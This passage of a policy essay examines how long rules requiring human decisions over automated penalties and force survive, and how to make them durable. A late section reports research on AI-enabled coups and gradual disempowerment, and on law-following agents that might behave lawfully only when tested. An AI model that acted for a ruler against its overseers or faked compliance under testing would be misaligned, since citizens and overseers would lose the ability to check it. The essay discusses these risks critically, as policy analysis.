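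British agencies can now automate decisions that the old law would have stopped, so Britain can produce better evidence than either side has offered. Section 80 does not require agencies to publish anything about the results, but ministers could ask them to report four numbers every year for each kind of automated penalty: how many penalties the software imposed, how many people asked for human intervention, how many penalties the reviewer changed, and how many errors an independent check found in the cases of people who never asked. Without the fourth number, a low rate of requests could mean either that the software works well or that the letters are not reaching people.

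## Estimating how long a human-decision rule delays automation

Article 22 of the GDPR lasted less than eight years in Britain before it was weakened, and it is still intact in the EU. The table gives dates for the main rules covered so far and shows how long each lasted. A rule counts as weakened from the first change, in its text or in a court's reading of it, that let an agency act with less human involvement than before. For rules still intact, the years are counted to December 2026.

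| Rule | Form | Took effect | First weakening | How | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: an officer approves each traffic fine | Statute | 1990 | 2016 | Redefinition: the Supreme Court held that the officer need not look for special circumstances first | 26 |
| Pentagon: senior officials review autonomous weapons | Directive | November 2012 | January 2023 | Wider exemption and waiver | 10.2 |
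| Britain: Article 22 | Regulation kept as national law | May 2018 | February 2026 | Repeal of the general prohibition | 7.7 |
| US Homeland Security: no arrest or penalty based solely on AI output | Directive | January 2025 | September 2026 | Waiver and redefinition | 1.7 |
| EU: the AI Act's human oversight duties | Regulation | Due August 2026 | July 2026 | Temporary exemption: a 16-month delay | 0 |
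| Michigan: an employee decides whether a claimant committed fraud | Statute | By December 2017 | None known | | 9.0 so far |
| EU: Article 22 | Regulation | May 2018 | None, but a proposal is pending | | 8.5 so far |
| San Francisco: no deadly force by robot | Ordinance | January 2023 | None | | 3.9 so far |
| Detroit: no arrest on a face match alone | Settlement | June 2024 | None | | 2.4 so far |
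| EU: a judge or independent authority approves live facial recognition | Regulation | February 2025 | None | | 1.8 so far |

### Why these dates are weak evidence of delay

Governments or courts have weakened five of the ten rules, after a median of 7.7 years. That figure ignores the five intact rules. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each survivor for as long as the trial has followed them. Applied to the table, the method takes the share of rules that survived each weakening, out of those still under observation, and multiplies the shares. For the first four weakenings, this gives

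9/10 × 8/9 × 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.32.

About 64% of the rules are intact after 7.7 years and 32% after 10.2 years, so the median life is 10.2 years. Removing the Pentagon directive from the data raises the median to 26 years, so the estimate is too sensitive to a single rule to use for forecasting.

The table also draws on rules that attracted lawsuits, campaigns or press coverage, often because somebody was trying to change them, so it probably exaggerates how often governments weaken such rules. It misses agencies that quietly ignore an unchanged rule.

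Deciding what counts as a weakening is difficult too. San Francisco's supervisors deleted the rule that a senior official must authorise deadly force by robot, but only because they banned such force altogether. A first weakening may also leave most of a rule in place. In 1990, two years after passing a law that required independent verification of computer matches, Congress let agencies skip it for some matches, but they must still verify the others.

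The main problem is that how long a rule is in force differs from how long it delays automation. The delay runs from *W*, the day an agency would have stopped using human decision-makers if the rule had not existed, to *R*, the day it actually does so. The table contains neither date. Britain's Article 22 probably did not delay automated benefit decisions, because an older statute already allowed them.

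The Pentagon's case shows why *W* is hard to estimate. Tan describes drones made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether to strike. The directive may be one reason, but Tan adds that armed forces also hold back because autonomous weapons can be hacked or attack the wrong target. An Israeli drone, the Harpy, could find and destroy radars by itself from the early 1990s, about twenty years before the directive existed, so any American reluctance in those years had other causes.

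### What better evidence would look like

A researcher could compare similar jurisdictions with and without a human-decision rule. Germany may offer such a comparison, because Bavaria's 2022 digital law lets agencies automate discretionary decisions that the federal procedure act would reserve for officials. In a hypothetical case, the same software becomes available to four pairs of similar towns, and one town in each pair has to keep a human decision.

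| Pair | Years until the town without the rule automates | Years until the town with the rule automates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 3 | Still waiting after 5 | At least 2 |

The rule delays automation by at least two years on average. Towns with the rule wait at least four years on average before automating, so an estimate based only on those towns would be twice the rule's real effect.

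Two biases would remain. Voters who reject such a rule may already favor automation more than voters who adopt it, which would make the rule look more effective than it is. A software company may also build one product that satisfies the strictest town and sell it everywhere. Towns without the rule would then wait too, and the comparison would understate the delay.

Internal documents can also help. If an agency planned to remove its reviewers in March 2027 but shelved the plan on legal advice, the plan gives *W* directly.

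### Six ways a rule fails

| Failure | What happens | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The rule stops covering some cases | A growing share of systems on the exempt list |
| Redefinition | The words stay the same but require less | Officials start to call decisions "support" or "leads" |
| Waiver | An official sets the rule aside for a particular use | Waivers that nobody publishes or that never expire |
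| Rising caseload | Reviewers have less and less time for each case | Minutes per case approach the time it takes to read a file |
| Lack of enforcement | The agency breaks the rule and nothing happens | Missed deadlines and vacant oversight posts |
| Repeal | Lawmakers or officials delete the rule | An official review, or a bill to "simplify" the law |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already shows several of these signs. Its January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 AI uses, almost 37% more than six months earlier. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that the department often used its power to decide that systems presumed to be high-impact are not.

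In a later update, made months after an April deadline, the customs agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier entries on risk management, according to FedScoop. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has not met even the Trump administration's own minimal transparency standards.

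Enforcement also depends on what kind of document contains the rule. In KJZZ's report, Alissa Czyz, who directed the congressional audit of AI projects, describes the Pentagon's 2021 tenets on responsible AI as "a memo", not a department instruction. An official can therefore ignore them without breaking an order.

Rising caseloads are the easiest failure to predict. If reviewers now have *t* minutes for each case, need *m* minutes to read a file, and the caseload grows by a share *g* each year while staffing stays the same, they run out of time after

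*n* = ln(*t* ÷ *m*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

If ten minutes are available, five are needed and growth is 40% a year, *n* is about two years. An agency could lose meaningful human involvement in that time even if the wording of the rule stays the same.

### Keeping people who can refuse

Rulers who want to use force unlawfully have usually needed many people to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April and credited citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police with making that vote possible.

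In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse if he had AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials and were loyal to him personally.

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar risk that does not require a coup. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles one at a time, often because competitors have already made the switch, the state has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress were interrupted, the replacement could stall while many people were still in their jobs.

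A human-decision rule in policing or the armed forces slows automation by keeping people in the chain of command. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through five commanders, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. The order gets through with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If obedient software replaces three of them, the probability rises to 0.8², or 64%. If it replaces all five, the order always gets through.

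Real commanders do not decide independently, and a leader can promote loyal ones. Officials also comply far more often than this argument allows for. Australian staff collected Robodebts for more than four years, although a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method. In 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion gave his men a chance to opt out before they shot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* that only 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided taking part. Refusal works when enough people refuse at once, or when the person who refuses is hard to replace. This favours requiring a human decision from people who are hard to replace, such as the officer who authorises an operation, as well as from those who carry it out.

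Another objection is that rivals may automate first. According to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI and the speed of war as possible reasons for full autonomy. The memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent obtained, describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", and requiring an operator for every target makes that harder. The objection is serious for missile defence and for drones that fight other armies, but it hardly applies at home, since no foreign rival forces a city to automate arrests or a ministry to automate benefit cuts. A legislature could therefore let the armed forces automate some attacks on enemy equipment and still require a person to approve any use of force against its own population. That distinction would be hard to maintain in a crisis,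 because the same drones could be used for both.

Human decision-makers also make mistakes, and some refuse orders that are lawful and fair. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. A rule can limit this danger by letting an official stop a penalty but not withhold something a person is entitled to.

Software that refuses unlawful orders might partly replace people who can refuse them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, because agents that will do anything could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. Under this proposal, the agents would have legal duties without being legal persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before trusting an agent with state power, governments should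 verify that it obeys the law even when someone instructs it not to.

This is stricter than current American policy. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the president's June memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and requires the government's use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution. But the passages AP quotes do not require the system itself to refuse an unlawful order.

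Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds legal models for giving AI agents duties without making them legal persons, but doubts that developers can reliably make an agent obey the law, because it might behave lawfully only during tests. Even a reliable agent would enforce a cruel law, and a ruler who controls parliament could write one. The agent would also make the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas a ruler has to win over human soldiers one unit at a time. Law-following software is therefore better used alongside human deciders than in place of them.

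### Design choices that could make a rule last

| Choice | Failure it counters | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A decision is void unless a named person made it | Lack of enforcement | The person may sign without looking |
| People affected can sue | Lack of enforcement, and redefinition if judges read the rule strictly | Many never learn that software decided |
| Waivers are public and expire | Waiver | Officials may keep renewing them |
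| Minimum staffing per case | Rising caseload | Staff with enough time may still defer to the software |
| Statutory rank | Changes that an agency could make alone | The legislature can still weaken the rule, as Britain's did |
| Constitutional rank | Repeal by an ordinary majority | Broad wording, which judges can narrow |

Giving a rule a higher legal rank makes it harder to repeal, but also makes its mistakes harder to correct, so a higher rank suits a short rule better than a detailed one. A staffing rule should set minutes per case instead of a number of posts, so that the required staffing grows with the workload.

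The DHS ban on acting solely on AI output could use most of these features. As MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports, the department issued the version with the waiver "quietly". Congress could put the ban in a statute:

"The Department may not arrest, search or fine a person, or refuse a benefit, unless a named officer has recorded evidence that does not come from AI output. A fine or refusal without this record is void. A person whom the Department arrests or searches without this record may sue for at least $5,000. The Secretary may waive this section for one system for 30 days, must publish the reasons first, and may not renew the waiver without Congress's consent. The Department must give officers at least ten minutes for each case."

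Declaring an arrest void would not undo it, so the remedy there has to be damages. A waiver would end after a month unless Congress agreed to extend it. The department has worked with a similar limit before. According to HSToday, its earlier directive on face recognition let a senior official approve an urgent new use for 30 days, in writing and with notice to the privacy and civil rights offices. For secret systems, the statute could require notice to the intelligence committees instead of publication.

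The ten-minute minimum would require the department to pay for 2,000 hours of review a month to issue 12,000 benefit refusals. That is the work of about 17 officers who each review files for 120 hours a month. If refusals doubled, the department would have to hire 17 more officers or issue fewer refusals. An officer could still accept bad output after ten minutes, so Congress would also have to require tests with planted errors to meet Green's objection that human oversight often gives false confidence.

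The department could no longer add an open-ended waiver or change the definition of sole reliance by itself, as it did 20 months after issuing the ban. Congress would have to pass either change, though it could do so in one clause of a large spending bill. A published waiver request would also give researchers the date on which the department wanted to act without a person. That date, *W*, is missing from every row of the first table.
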